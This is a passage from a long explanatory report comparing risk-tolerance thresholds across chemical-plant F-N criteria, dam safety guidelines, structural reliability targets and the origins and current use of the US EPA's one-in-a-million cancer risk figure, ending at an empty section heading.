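Read literally, Hong Kong's rule allows an accident with 999 deaths about once in a million years but never allows one with 1,001. The Sandia researchers point out that this cut-off requires a frequency of zero, which an operator may be unable to prove. They say that many analysts therefore extend the line downwards instead, requiring lower frequencies as the number of deaths rises. The choice matters when applying these criteria to a much larger catastrophe, because only the sloping line permits one at any frequency.

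### Should large accidents count for more?

An accident that kills 100 people can do more damage than 100 accidents that kill one each. Duijm gives two reasons. A large accident may overwhelm the emergency services, so that injured people die who would otherwise have lived. It may also kill so many people in one neighbourhood or workplace that those left behind cannot cope as they would with ordinary deaths.

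These reasons support a slope steeper than −1 but do not establish how steep it should be. Duijm admits that there are "no specific arguments" for −2, because nobody can put numbers on the harms he describes. He suggests that −1 would be reasonable for accidents with up to about three to five deaths, which emergency services can handle, and that the line could be steeper than −2 above 500 to 1,000 deaths. He doubts that varying the slope this way would change many decisions in Denmark, because a plant that breaks the criterion usually does so in the middle of its curve.

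*Societal risk criteria*, an article by the risk consultancy Risktec, says one practical reason for a steep line is that it favours designs with less potential for disaster. For example, a company might store a toxic gas in several small tanks instead of one large one, even if small leaks became slightly more common. The article also says the Dutch line is so restrictive that "it raises a question about its merits".

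There is limited evidence for the usual argument for a steep line, that the public reacts more strongly to one disaster than to the same number of deaths in separate accidents. O'Donnell reports that a literature review for HSE found little sign that society is averse to multiple deaths as such. People seemed to react to the type of accident, especially if it inspired dread, and to whether a government or business might be to blame. They also wanted more done to prevent accidents that seemed to warn of future dangers. A second report for HSE found some support for considering the size of an accident in decisions, but the balance of opinion was against giving multiple deaths extra weight in the calculation.

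If those reviews are right, the number of deaths is a poor guide to public alarm. A small radiation leak that a company had concealed might cause more concern than a larger fire that nobody could have prevented, even though the fire would count as worse under a steep F-N line.

Extra aversion can also produce inconsistent decisions. Suppose an authority weights accidents by the square of the number of deaths, and a developer wants to house 100 people where one accident would kill them all. The weight is 100², or 10,000. If the developer applies separately for ten groups of ten, and the authority considers each application on its own, the weights add up to only 1,000. O'Donnell warns about this kind of "salami slicing" when measures weight large accidents more heavily.

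F-N lines have a related weakness even with a slope of −1. A plant whose only possible accident would kill 500 people once in 400,000 years fails Hong Kong's criterion, although it would kill only one person every 800 years on average. A plant just inside the line at every point up to 1,000 deaths would pass, although it would kill about six times as many people on average. O'Donnell mentions doubts about basing decisions on F-N curves, but says they are generally accepted as the best way to present societal risk and have no significant disadvantages.

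Analysts can also check a steep line only so far down. The teams in the ammonia study disagreed widely about how often accidents would happen, and accidents rare enough to meet the Dutch target for 1,000 deaths are even harder to estimate. Duijm notes that the official Dutch handbook leaves out accidents expected less than once in 100 million years. The calculation would therefore omit an accident expected once in 200 million years, even if it would kill more than 1,000 people and so exceed the Dutch target by a factor of five.

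## How do dam safety and structural codes compare?

Among the rules for chemical plants, only Britain's general scheme uses one in ten thousand a year as the upper limit for people at home. Dam engineers in Australia and the United States use the same figure. Building codes contain a figure near the low end of the band, about 1.3 in a million a year, but this is the calculated chance that a structure fails, and a person's chance of dying in that structure is much lower.

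### The person below the dam

The Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD), a voluntary association of dam organisations and professionals, publishes guidelines that Australian states use in regulating dams. Safavian and van Heerden's *Risk-based approach for safety review of tailings dams* applies the current edition, from 2022, to a dam that holds mine waste, and gives the individual risk threshold for existing dams as one in ten thousand a year. For new dams, writers usually quote the 2003 edition's figure of one in 100,000. That figure probably still stands, since ANCOLD describes the framework of its newer guidelines as "essentially as detailed" in 2003.

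Safavian and van Heerden estimated that the mine-waste dam had an 8.5 in a million chance of failing each year, mostly from an earthquake turning the waste to liquid. They put the individual risk of death at 4.2 in a million a year, about half the failure rate, which means that a person had roughly an even chance of being in the way and dying if the dam failed. That risk was less than a twentieth of ANCOLD's limit. It was about four times the Dutch limit for homes near chemical plants, although in most of the accident scenarios the people at risk were mine workers.

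The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) adopted ANCOLD's figure of one in ten thousand a year in its dam safety regulation, *ER 1110-2-1156* (2014). The limit applies to the identifiable person or group whose location puts them most at risk, and it covers only the risk added by a breach. It excludes deaths that a flood would have caused even with the dam intact.

USACE limits the chance that a dam fails to one in ten thousand a year, the same as its limit on individual risk. A person's chance of being killed by a dam failure can't exceed the chance that the dam fails, so a dam that meets the failure limit also meets the individual risk limit. In practice the failure limit is stricter, because some people will be away from home and others will get out in time.

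The Bureau of Reclamation, which is responsible for 360 dams and dikes in the western United States whose failure could do serious harm, has no separate figure for individual risk. Its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) instead use a failure probability of one in ten thousand a year, which the bureau calls the basic level of protection for residents downstream, however few there are.

The bureau justifies the figure by comparing it with ordinary mortality. About 0.9 per cent of Americans died in 2019, which is 90 times one in ten thousand, so living below a dam at the threshold makes a "comparatively minor" difference to an average person's risk of death. But deaths among old people account for much of that average. A child is far less likely to die in a given year, so the same dam raises a child's risk by a much larger proportion.

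USACE also appealed to mortality when it chose one in ten thousand for people behind levees. According to USACE's *PB 2019-04* (2019), the goal is to keep levees from raising anybody's probability of death above annual mortality rates. Taken literally, that goal would rule out any added risk. Presumably the added risk should be small compared with the existing risk, but the goal doesn't specify how small.

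Dutch flood policy is stricter than any of these rules for existing dams. Accounts of it usually say that by 2050 everyone living behind the flood defences should have a yearly risk of drowning no higher than one in 100,000. If so, the Dutch accept ten times as much risk from flooding as they allow a chemical plant to impose on ordinary housing. The calculations also differ, because the flood figure allows for evacuation and the location-based risk used for chemical plants does not.

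| Body | Existing structure | New structure | What the figure limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCOLD | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 (as usually quoted) | Risk to the individual most at risk |
| USACE, dams | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000, though it expects designers to do better | Extra risk from a breach to the person or group most at risk |
| Bureau of Reclamation | 1 in 10,000 | "Comfortably below" the guideline | Chance that the dam fails |
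| Dutch flood policy (as usually described) | 1 in 100,000 by 2050 | Same | Risk to a person living behind the defences |

### Why existing dams get the looser figure

An existing dam is much harder to change than a new one, for which the engineer can still choose a better site or a wider spillway. The *Guidance Note on Dam Safety Management* (2024) from DEECA, the department that regulates dams in the Australian state of Victoria, says that bringing many existing dams up to the standards for new ones may be infeasible, impractical or unreasonable. The department wants the operators of these dams to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and to make at least the simple, cheap improvements.

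This is a reason to spend less on old dams, but it does not make the people below them any safer. USACE distinguishes two principles that can conflict here. Equity requires that nobody bear more than a certain risk, whatever it costs to protect them, while efficiency requires that money go where it does the most good. USACE uses equity to set the limit and efficiency to decide how far below it the owner should reduce the risk. Making the limit ten times looser for existing dams lets cost influence a limit that was supposed to apply regardless of cost.

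In a poster for ANCOLD, Nielsen and Buckman argue on grounds of equity that old and new dams should face the same threshold, one in 100,000 a year. They would still consider the age of the people most at risk, the dam's wider benefits and whether further precautions are practicable. USACE also applies a single threshold to old and new dams, but sets it ten times higher, at one in 10,000 a year, and relies on the ALARP principle to make new dams safer.

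The choice may affect fewer dams than one would expect because, according to DEECA, the criteria for accidents that kill many people usually have more influence on decisions. The individual figure matters most when one household lives close to the dam and the town is much further downstream. Engineers have used various methods to estimate individual risk. Maslin, Foster and McDonald reviewed these methods and call consistency across the industry "essential".

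### What dam engineers do with one in a million

USACE adopts the British scheme of three risk regions but does not apply the lowest, "broadly acceptable", to its dams. HSE defined broadly acceptable risks as those from activities that are not very hazardous or that operators can readily control. A large reservoir above a town is inherently dangerous, so USACE considers it inappropriate to manage its dams as if they posed that kind of risk. A dam's owner must keep monitoring it no matter how low its calculated risk is.

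The Bureau of Reclamation has a threshold of one in a million a year, but it applies to the failure of the dam, and the bureau set it for financial reasons. Many of the bureau's dams have failure probabilities between one in a million and one in ten thousand. Without this threshold, a very safe dam above a city would compete for repair money with dams much more likely to fail and easier to fix. The bureau does not argue that people downstream would regard one in a million as trivial.

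Between its two thresholds, the bureau lowers the permitted failure probability as the potential death toll rises. The guideline is one in ten thousand for a failure that would kill up to 10 people, one in 100,000 for 100 deaths and one in a million for 1,000. These are the same values as on Hong Kong's criterion line for chemical plants. Beyond 1,000 deaths, where Hong Kong's line stops, the bureau's guideline stays level at one in a million, even for a dam that could kill 10,000 people. (The bureau does expect its engineers to look harder for practicable improvements as the number of possible deaths grows.)

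The bureau treats all these thresholds as aids to a decision. A dam may stay above the line if there is a well-founded written case for leaving it alone, and engineers may recommend work on a dam below the line. They may not save money by leaving out a standard safety feature because the risk estimate is favourable. The bureau says its guidelines make no broader claim about what level of risk society should accept in exchange for benefits, so counting it among the regulators that have judged one in ten thousand a year tolerable would misrepresent its position.

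### The reliability index

Structural engineers express safety as a reliability index, written β (beta). It measures how far a structure's expected strength exceeds the expected load, relative to the uncertainty in both. In the simplest case, where strength and load vary independently and follow the normal bell curve,

β = (average strength − average load) / √(σ² of strength + σ² of load)

where σ is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The probability of failure is the part of the bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below the average, written Φ(−β).

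Suppose beams of a certain design can carry 200 tonnes on average, with a standard deviation of 20 tonnes. The heaviest load in a year averages 82.5 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 15. The average margin is 117.5 tonnes and the combined standard deviation is 25, so β, the ratio of the two, is 4.7. The chance of failure in a year is then about 1.3 in a million.

That probability depends heavily on the assumed spread. If the standard deviation of the load were 20 tonnes instead of 15, with the same average load and average beam strength, β would drop to about 4.15 and the chance of failure would be more than 12 times higher.

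A reliability index is hard to interpret without the period it covers. For ordinary homes and offices, the European standard EN 1990, the head code of the Eurocodes, sets an index of 4.7 for one year or 3.8 for 50 years. The 50-year index converts to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000, roughly 50 times the one-year figure, so both express the same target. This conversion assumes that each year's risk is independent, but a beam made with bad concrete is weak every year, so a building's failures are spread less evenly over time than the conversion implies.

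The code requires a one-year reliability index of 5.2 for grandstands and concert halls, which corresponds to a failure probability of about one in 10 million. For farm buildings that people rarely enter, it requires only 4.2, or about 13 in a million.

These targets come from the first generation of Eurocodes. *EN 1990 Eurocode* (Formichi, 2025) describes a second generation with separate parts for new and existing structures. In Britain, the first generation remains the applicable standard until 30 March 2028 unless a project specifies otherwise, according to BSI's *Eurocode. Basis of structural and geotechnical design*. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) reports that the targets are still under discussion.

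The target in the American standard ASCE 7-22 is easy to misread if the period it covers is left out. STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* gives the target for ordinary buildings as an index of 3.0, corresponding to a yearly failure probability of 3 in 100,000. A one-year index of 3.0 would mean a yearly failure probability of about 1 in 740, so the two figures agree only if the index covers 50 years. Comparing it directly with the Eurocode's one-year index of 4.7 would make American buildings seem a thousand times more likely to fail, when the yearly targets differ by a factor of about 23. The American figure also applies only to ductile failures, in which steel bends before it breaks.

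The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) varies its targets with the cost of making a building safer. In JCSS's *Target Reliability*, the one-year reliability index for an office or apartment block is 4.4 if the cost of extra safety is low, 4.2 if it is normal and 3.3 if it is high. The corresponding failure probabilities are about 5, 10 and 500 in a million. Even for an ordinary office block at normal cost, the Eurocode and JCSS target probabilities differ by nearly a factor of ten. Across all JCSS building classes, the targets range from one in a million to one in a thousand. The international standard ISO 2394, last revised in 2015, is usually quoted as giving the same economic targets, with separate minimum levels for protecting life.

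### From a failed building to a dead person

To turn a failure probability into an individual risk, one has to multiply by the chance that the person is inside and the chance that the failure kills them. Take a resident who is at home 60 per cent of the time, and suppose that a collapse kills 20 per cent of the people inside. With the Eurocode's target,

1.3 in a million × 0.6 × 0.2 = about 0.16 in a million a year

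This is about a sixth of the lower end of the common band. It may overstate the risk, because the index often describes a single beam or column, which can fail without bringing down the building. It may also understate the risk, because a building with several equally weak points is more likely to fail than any one of them, and most people spend time in more than one building.

The table applies the same two assumptions to the other targets, with earthquakes in the last row. ideCAD, a maker of structural design software, reports that the target in the 2016 edition of the American standard was, in most places, a 1 per cent chance of collapse in 50 years.

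| Target for ordinary buildings | As the code states it | Chance of failure per year, in a million | Individual risk per year, in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurocode | Index 4.7 for one year | 1.3 | 0.16 |
| JCSS, normal cost of safety | Index 4.2 for one year | 10 | 1.2 |
| ASCE 7-22, ductile failure | Index 3.0 for 50 years | 30 | 3.6 |
| ASCE 7-16, earthquakes | 1 per cent in 50 years | 200 | 24 |

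The individual risks differ by up to a factor of 150, although all four rows concern ordinary buildings. The assumption that 20 per cent of occupants die fits a sudden collapse better than a roof that sags under snow, so the third row probably overstates the risk. The earthquake target is loose because high reliability becomes prohibitively expensive when the load is very uncertain, a reason JCSS gives for such cases.

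### Where the targets came from

Code writers usually calibrated their reliability targets to existing structures instead of deriving them from a tolerable chance of death. A committee took structures that complied with the old code and had performed well, calculated their reliability indices, and set the new target near the typical result. It then adjusted the safety factors in the new code so that designs would reach that target. This was sensible, since builders had long experience with the old designs and none with the new theory, but it means the target reflects how strong buildings already were.

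It also ties the target to the statistics the committee used. As the beam example showed, a different assumption about the spread of loads can change the calculated failure probability tenfold, even though the beam is the same. Engineers therefore call these probabilities nominal. They are useful for comparing two designs analysed in the same way, but they do not predict how many buildings will collapse.

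A safety factor calibrated to an average can hide differences in risk between places, as happened with snow loads in the United States. From 1980, engineers there multiplied the heaviest snow expected in 50 years by 1.6, a factor derived by averaging over eight locations. It made some roofs stronger than necessary and others too weak. Minneapolis gets heavy snow every winter, so its worst year is not much worse than usual. Baltimore gets more winter precipitation, but much of it falls as rain or melts between storms, so an unusually cold winter could leave far more snow on a roof than people there had seen.

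The 2022 edition replaced the factor with loads calculated to give every place the same reliability. Baltimore's design snow load rose by half, which added about 1 per cent to the cost of two metal buildings that STRUCTURE magazine describes. The average total roof load across the country rose by only 5 per cent, so the new method mainly spread the existing level of safety more evenly. It also required engineers to estimate failures expected once in 30,000 years from weather records that often cover less than 50 years.

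JCSS instead derived its targets from cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures, and says they are compatible with calibration studies. This method partly resembles the ALARP test in the middle of HSE's scheme. JCSS also recommends a lower reliability target for existing structures, because strengthening a finished building costs more than designing a new one well. Dam engineers give the same reason for treating old dams more leniently.

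### Failures outside the model

The JCSS targets apply to structures as designed and explicitly exclude failures caused by human error or ignorance. Investigators generally trace most collapses to such errors in design, construction or use. If errors caused nine out of ten collapses, the real failure rate would be ten times the nominal one, and the resident in the Eurocode example would have a yearly risk of about 1.6 in a million instead of 0.16. Better checking of drawings and building sites would then protect that resident more than a stricter index, which would reduce only the tenth of the risk that the model covers.

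In 1978 the engineer of the new Citicorp tower in New York found that contractors had bolted joints that he had expected them to weld. He calculated that, if the power failed, a storm expected about once in 16 years could topple the building. Welders then strengthened the joints. The code's target for the tower would not have revealed the problem.

Teton Dam in Idaho failed in 1976 after a late change in its design. To reduce the work of sealing fractured rock with grout, the designers dug deep trenches into the foundation and filled them with compacted soil. The Bureau of Reclamation recalls that the trenches looked like a kind it had long experience with, so nobody immediately saw the danger of placing soil that water could wash away against open cracks. The bureau now requires a risk analysis of new designs and believes that engineers reviewing such a change today would look for this kind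 of failure, but they would still have to think of it before they could assign it a probability.

### Which end of the band finds support

Dam safety practice supports the upper end of the band. Australian and American dam bodies use one in ten thousand a year, and two of them apply it directly to the person most at risk. The figure is therefore used outside British industry, though the dam bodies took their general approach partly from HSE. The support is mainly for existing dams, because for new ones ANCOLD's usual figure is ten times stricter and the American agencies expect designers to do better than the limit.

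Neither field gives much support to treating one in a million as a risk that people may ignore. USACE rejects the idea of a negligible risk for its dams, and the Bureau of Reclamation uses the number to decide where spending on repairs will do little good. The Eurocode's target failure probability of 1.3 in a million resembles the lower end of the band only because the code states it for one year. The same target is 7 in 100,000 over 50 years, and it is well below one in a million when converted to an annual risk of death.

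Both fields also stop relying on their ordinary figures when a failure would be bad enough. USACE requires an official review of the benefits and risks for any dam whose failure could kill 1,000 people or more. JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis for structures whose failure would cause extreme losses, both in total and relative to the cost of construction, and adds that the conclusion might be not to build.

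## Is the American one-in-a-million cancer figure the same number?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also uses the figures one in 10,000 and one in a million to judge cancer-causing air pollution. EPA's figures are risks over a lifetime, whereas HSE's are risks per year, so EPA's are about 70 times stricter. They are also risks of getting cancer rather than of dying.

The policy dates from EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), a rule on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. EPA wanted to limit the lifetime cancer risk to about one in 10,000 for the person most exposed to a plant's emissions, and to no more than about one in a million for as many people as possible.

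### Seventy years or one

EPA assumes 70 years of exposure, so dividing its figures by 70 gives the yearly risk. One in 10,000 becomes about 1.4 in a million a year, and one in a million becomes about 1.4 in 100 million a year. The table puts the British and American figures in the same units.

| Figure | As the regulator states it | Per year, in a million | Over 70 years, in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
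| HSE, intolerable above this level | 1 in 10,000 a year | 100 | 7,000 |
| HSE, broadly acceptable below this level | 1 in 1 million a year | 1 | 70 |
| EPA, usual maximum for the most exposed person | 1 in 10,000 per lifetime | 1.4 | 100 |
| EPA, goal for as many people as possible | 1 in 1 million per lifetime | 0.014 | 1 |

The top of EPA's range is only slightly above the bottom of HSE's. A yearly risk of one in 100,000, in the middle of HSE's tolerable region, is about seven times EPA's usual maximum. EPA's lower figure is far below the common band, and the closest European figure to it is the old Dutch "negligible" level of one in 100 million a year.

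Popular comparisons often use a third unit, the risk of doing something once. *One in a Million*, a column by Dini for the metal-finishing trade, lists activities that each add a one in a million chance of death, such as cycling 10 miles or driving 300 miles. By that measure, HSE's broadly acceptable level equals the risk of driving 300 miles every year, while EPA's goal equals the risk of driving 300 miles over a lifetime, or about four miles a year.

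### An upper bound on cases of cancer

Even in the same units, the figures are not fully comparable. EPA estimates the chance of getting cancer for someone who breathes the highest modelled concentration 24 hours a day for 70 years. It calls the result an upper bound that the true risk is unlikely to exceed. HSE's general figures are risks of death, and British analysts allow for the time people spend elsewhere.

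Suppose a resident's estimated cancer risk is at EPA's usual maximum, 1.4 in a million a year, but the resident is home only two-thirds of the time and half of the cancers are fatal. The yearly risk of death is then about 0.5 in a million, half of HSE's broadly acceptable level. The actual risk could be much lower, because EPA's estimate is an upper bound.

Cancer usually develops long after exposure and kills mostly older people, while an explosion can kill a child. Victims of a chemical plant accident therefore tend to lose more years of life, which makes EPA's policy even stricter by comparison.

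On the other hand, EPA judged benzene separately for each type of plant, and a household may breathe several pollutants from several plants. EPA said it would take this into account but set no limit on the total.

### The Supreme Court's benzene decision

Lawyers and safety specialists also use "benzene decision" for a U.S. Supreme Court case about workplaces, decided in 1980, nine years before EPA's rule. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, the Court rejected an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standard that lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA's policy was that employers should reduce exposure to a carcinogen as far as feasible, because nobody had shown any level to be safe.

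Justice Stevens, writing for himself and two others, concluded that OSHA first had to show a "significant risk". According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the case, OSHA needed substantial evidence that long-term exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed such a risk.

Stevens wrote that a "one in a billion" chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be a significant risk. He thought a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2 per cent benzene had a "one in a thousand" chance of being fatal. He added that the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket" and that it was for OSHA to decide, in the first instance, what counted as significant.

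The case did not establish either number as a limit. Stevens expressly declined to say what findings would be enough to show a significant risk. Only three of the nine justices endorsed the passage with the illustrations. Justice Powell joined much of the opinion but not that part, and he did not think the law required OSHA to quantify the risk in every case. A fifth justice voted against the standard because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the basic policy choice to the agency. The other four dissented.

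People nevertheless cite the decision as if it had set a threshold. Korchevskiy writes in *The Safety Threshold*, a column for workplace hygienists, that the court "held" that a lifetime risk of fatal disease above one in a thousand should not be tolerated. Stevens said only that a reasonable person might consider such odds significant, and he did not say what period they covered.

The risks in his two illustrations are also closer than they look, because one is for a single drink and the other for regular exposure. Five drinks of water a day for 70 years is about 128,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the lifetime risk is about one in 7,800, which is above the maximum that EPA later adopted for air pollution.

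An industry witness in the case gave a more realistic number, estimating that existing exposure would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. For each worker, that is a risk of at most one in 90,000 a year, or one in 2,000 over a working life of 45 years. The same risk looks tiny or substantial depending on the period. OSHA did not trust the estimate, partly because a study of about 600 more heavily exposed workers had found seven excess leukaemia deaths in 25 years.

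HSE's upper limit for workers is also one in a thousand, but per year, which comes to about one in 22 over 45 years. Korchevskiy reports that NIOSH, the American research institute for workplace safety, uses one in 10,000 over 45 years for carcinogens, which is about 450 times stricter than HSE's limit.

### How EPA arrived at its range

EPA had to decide what level of cancer risk was acceptable because it lost a court case about vinyl chloride, a carcinogen used to make plastic. The Clean Air Act required EPA to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". EPA had taken this to mean the lowest emissions that the best available technology could achieve, when the cost of eliminating the remaining risk would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This was much like the British ALARP test, but without an upper limit on risk.

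The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected that approach in 1987 in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency*. The judges had asked about a carcinogen known to cause harm at 100 parts per million. EPA's lawyer answered that the agency could set the limit at 99 if that was the lowest feasible level and going lower would cost far too much. The judges pointed out that exposure at 99 would almost certainly still harm people.

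The court required two steps:

1. EPA must decide what level of emissions is "safe", considering only health and ignoring cost and technology.
2. It may then consider cost and technology in deciding how much further to reduce emissions, to provide the ample margin.

The court held that "safe" did not have to mean free of risk, and that EPA had to judge which risks were acceptable "in the world in which we live". It gave no number and noted how uncertain the estimates were. Scientists often estimate cancer risk at low doses by extending a straight line down from what they measure at high doses. The court warned that this method mathematically produces a risk for even the smallest dose, whether or not such doses are known to cause harm.

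In 1988 EPA asked the public to comment on four ways of taking the first step. It could weigh all the health evidence case by case, allow no more than one cancer case a year in total, or limit the most exposed person's lifetime risk to either one in 10,000 or one in a million. Most commenters wanted the case-by-case approach or the one-in-a-million limit, and few supported one in 10,000.

EPA chose a combination. It generally presumes that a risk of up to about one in 10,000 is acceptable for the most exposed person, but this is not "a rigid line". EPA also considers how many people are exposed, how many cancers it expects and how good the evidence is, so it can reject a lower risk or accept a higher one. In the second step, when EPA may consider cost, it aims to keep the risk at or below one in a million for as many people as possible.

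EPA gave two main reasons for choosing one in 10,000. The first was that the figure lay within the range of risks people commonly face and was lower than many of them. But EPA's survey covered lifetime risks of early death from one in 10 to one in 10 million, so almost any figure would have fitted. The second was that EPA had often made decisions on this basis before, and there is some independent support for that. *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) cites a review of 132 federal decisions in which regulators in practice accepted a risk of about one in 10,000. EPA was therefore largely writing down existing practice, as committees did when they calibrated building codes to existing buildings.

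EPA's decisions on benzene show how the second step works. Plants making ethylbenzene and styrene, two chemicals used in plastics, exposed the most affected person to a lifetime cancer risk of 2 in 100,000, 20 times the one-in-a-million goal. But EPA expected their benzene to cause only one cancer every 300 years nationwide. It required no further controls, which would have cost about $200,000 a year and cut emissions by less than 1 per cent. On those figures, preventing one cancer would have cost more than $6 billion.

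It did tighten the rules for benzene storage tanks, where the highest risk was between 4 in 100,000 and 4 in 10,000. The new standards were expected to reduce that to 3 in 100,000. After all the decisions, more than 99 per cent of people within 50 kilometres of the plants had an estimated risk no higher than about one in a million, but the rest were not entitled to that level of protection.

According to *It's a question of balance* (Ochert, 2000), Congress considered a proposal to shut down immediately any factory that added a one in a million lifetime risk of cancer. John Graham, who later founded a centre for risk analysis at Harvard, was appalled, and pointed out that a newborn baby had a four in a million lifetime risk of being killed on the ground by a crashing aeroplane. (Unlike many such comparisons, this one uses lifetime figures for both risks.) Lawyers usually summarise the 1990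 amendments to the Clean Air Act as letting EPA keep its 1989 approach and making one in a million the level at which EPA must consider whether further standards are needed.

### Where the American figure came from

The number is older than EPA's policy and was first used for drug residues in meat. Kelly, a toxicologist at a consulting firm, traced it to a cranberry scare. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, inspectors found traces of a carcinogenic weedkiller in some of the crop, and the government advised people not to buy cranberries. The health secretary then asked the National Cancer Institute to help decide which carcinogens were safe, and at what levels.

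Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan, two scientists at the institute, published a method in 1961 for working out how many animals a safety test needed. They first had to define "safe", and for the sake of discussion they assumed it meant a one in 100 million chance of developing cancer. When Kelly asked Mantel how he chose this number, he said, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed such a number because of DES, a hormone that farmers gave to cattle to make them grow. DES causes cancer, and the law allowed such drugs in livestock only if no residue remained in the meat. As chemists became able to detect smaller amounts, FDA had to decide how sensitive a test should be. In 1973 it proposed using Mantel and Bryan's one in 100 million. The final rule in 1977 instead used one in a million, which FDA described as an "essentially zero" lifetime risk. FDA had specifically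 asked for comments on the threshold, but it received only two comments on the proposed rules.

Joseph Rodricks, who worked at FDA at the time, recalls in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (2019) that Peter Barton Hutt, FDA's chief lawyer, proposed one in a million together with a different way of calculating risk. Researchers had shown that Mantel and Bryan's method could underestimate the risk at low doses. Hutt wanted to use a straight line instead, on the assumption that even the smallest dose carries some risk. Crump (2018), in *Cancer Risk Assessment and the Biostatistical Revolution of the 1970s*, explains that scientists were coming to believe a mutation in a single cell could start a cancer.

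The new target was a hundred times looser, but the change in method could still make the limit stricter overall. Mantel and Bryan's method is usually described as assuming that risk follows a bell curve, moving by one standard deviation for each tenfold change in dose. Suppose a certain dose gives 1 per cent of animals cancer. Reducing the risk to one in 100 million then requires a dose about 1,900 times smaller. If risk instead falls in a straight line with dose, reducing it to one in a million requires a dose 10,000 times smaller. In this example, Hutt's proposal would allow only about a fifth as much of the drug.

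On this account, the figure was somewhat less arbitrary than "out of a hat" suggests, because Hutt paired it with a more cautious calculation. The account does not explain why he chose one in a million rather than one in 100,000 or one in 10 million.

### What officials remembered

By 1991 American agencies were using one in a million for pesticides, hazardous waste and much else. Kelly telephoned federal and state agencies to ask where the figure came from, and also tried the White House, Greenpeace and two former heads of EPA. No official she contacted at an agency using the figure knew its basis, and nobody could produce a document that explained it. Some guessed it came from pesticide law or the chance of being struck by lightning. One had assumed that "one-in-a-million sounded like such a nice phrase", and another thought several agencies had agreed on it behind closed doors.

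Kelly's survey was informal, and she does not say how many people she called. It shows that officials had forgotten the reasons for the figure, not that there had never been any. She was also arguing that the country was spending billions of dollars cleaning up waste sites to a needlessly strict standard.

Kelly's stronger criticism is that agencies had changed what the number was for. The FDA used one in a million as the risk below which it need not investigate further, and specifically said this was not an acceptable level of residue. Other agencies later treated it as the maximum risk they should allow. Kelly compares this to deciding that a car moving at one mile an hour is practically stationary, then making one mile an hour the speed limit. HSE and the Dutch government differ in a similar way over one in a million a year.

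The 1986 manual for Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, called for a lifetime cancer risk between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million. In 1990 EPA narrowed the range to between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and made one in a million the "point of departure" for setting the target at each site. In some circumstances EPA could accept a risk above one in 10,000.

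New Jersey's policy for waste incinerators resembled HSE's scheme even more closely. Officials regarded an added risk below one in a million as negligible and anything above one in 10,000 as unacceptable, and judged risks in between case by case. The three regions and both numbers match HSE's, but New Jersey's numbers were for the risk of cancer over a lifetime, while HSE's are for risk per year. Somebody collecting thresholds could easily mistake New Jersey for another regulator that had adopted the common band.

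Kelly overstates her case when she writes that agencies applied one in a million almost exclusively to waste sites, pesticides and certain carcinogens, and not to air. EPA had made it a goal for air pollution two years earlier. The goal affected which plants had to do more, although it was not EPA's definition of acceptable risk.

### Ethylene oxide in 2025 and 2026

EPA still uses the range but now wants to limit when it has to. The current dispute is about ethylene oxide, a gas that sterilises about half of the medical devices used in the United States. People who breathe it for years have a higher risk of leukaemia, breast cancer and other cancers.

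EPA reviewed the plants that use the gas in 2006 and concluded that the cancer risk was below the level it generally considered acceptable. Ten years later it revised its estimate of how toxic the gas was. According to HealthDay's *New EPA Rule Could Loosen Limits on Medical Device Sterilization Gas Emissions* (2026), studies had shown it to be 30 times more toxic to adults than scientists had believed, and 60 times more toxic to children. With a thirtyfold increase, a lifetime risk of 10 in a million becomes 300 in a million, three times EPA's usual maximum, even though the air has not changed. (The 2006 review used a Californian estimate of toxicity, so the actual increase since then may have been different.)

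EPA issued stricter standards in 2024 after a second review of the risk. The agency found that 23 of 88 plants posed high lifetime cancer risks to surrounding communities, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. "High" presumably means a lifetime risk above about one in 10,000. EPA expected the new standards to cut emissions by about 90 per cent.

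In July 2025 President Trump exempted 40 plants from those standards for two years. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) then proposed withdrawing the standards that were based on risk. EPA argues that the Clean Air Act allows only one review of the remaining cancer risk for each type of plant, within eight years of the first standards, and that it completed the review for these plants in 2006. It would still have to review the available technology at least every eight years, but it considers cost in those reviews. According to Harvard's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026), EPA also argues that it should not have relied on its 2016 toxicity estimate.

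Neither argument depends on changing the figures of one in 10,000 or one in a million, but the first would make both much less useful. If EPA is right, it could not carry out a new risk review when scientists discovered that a gas was more dangerous than they had thought, or when a developer built houses beside a plant. In 2006 EPA took the opposite view, saying it did not need to allow for future houses because it could revisit any rule if there was enough evidence.

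EPA also cites the benefits of the plants in arguing for the change. AP's *EPA moves to weaken pollution limits on chemical* (2026) reports the agency's concern that the 2024 standards threaten the supply of sterile medical equipment. HealthDay reports that the proposal could save companies about $43 million a year. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, disputes the legal argument and defends the 2016 estimate. It warns that weaker standards would expose 14 million people living near the plants to a higher risk of cancer.

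In March 2026 HealthDay expected a final rule within about a year. Meanwhile, neighbours may find it harder to learn their risk. *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) reports that EPA's estimates of cancer risk from air pollution, which communities had relied on for decades, were missing in 2026.

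## Did regulators copy the figures from one another?

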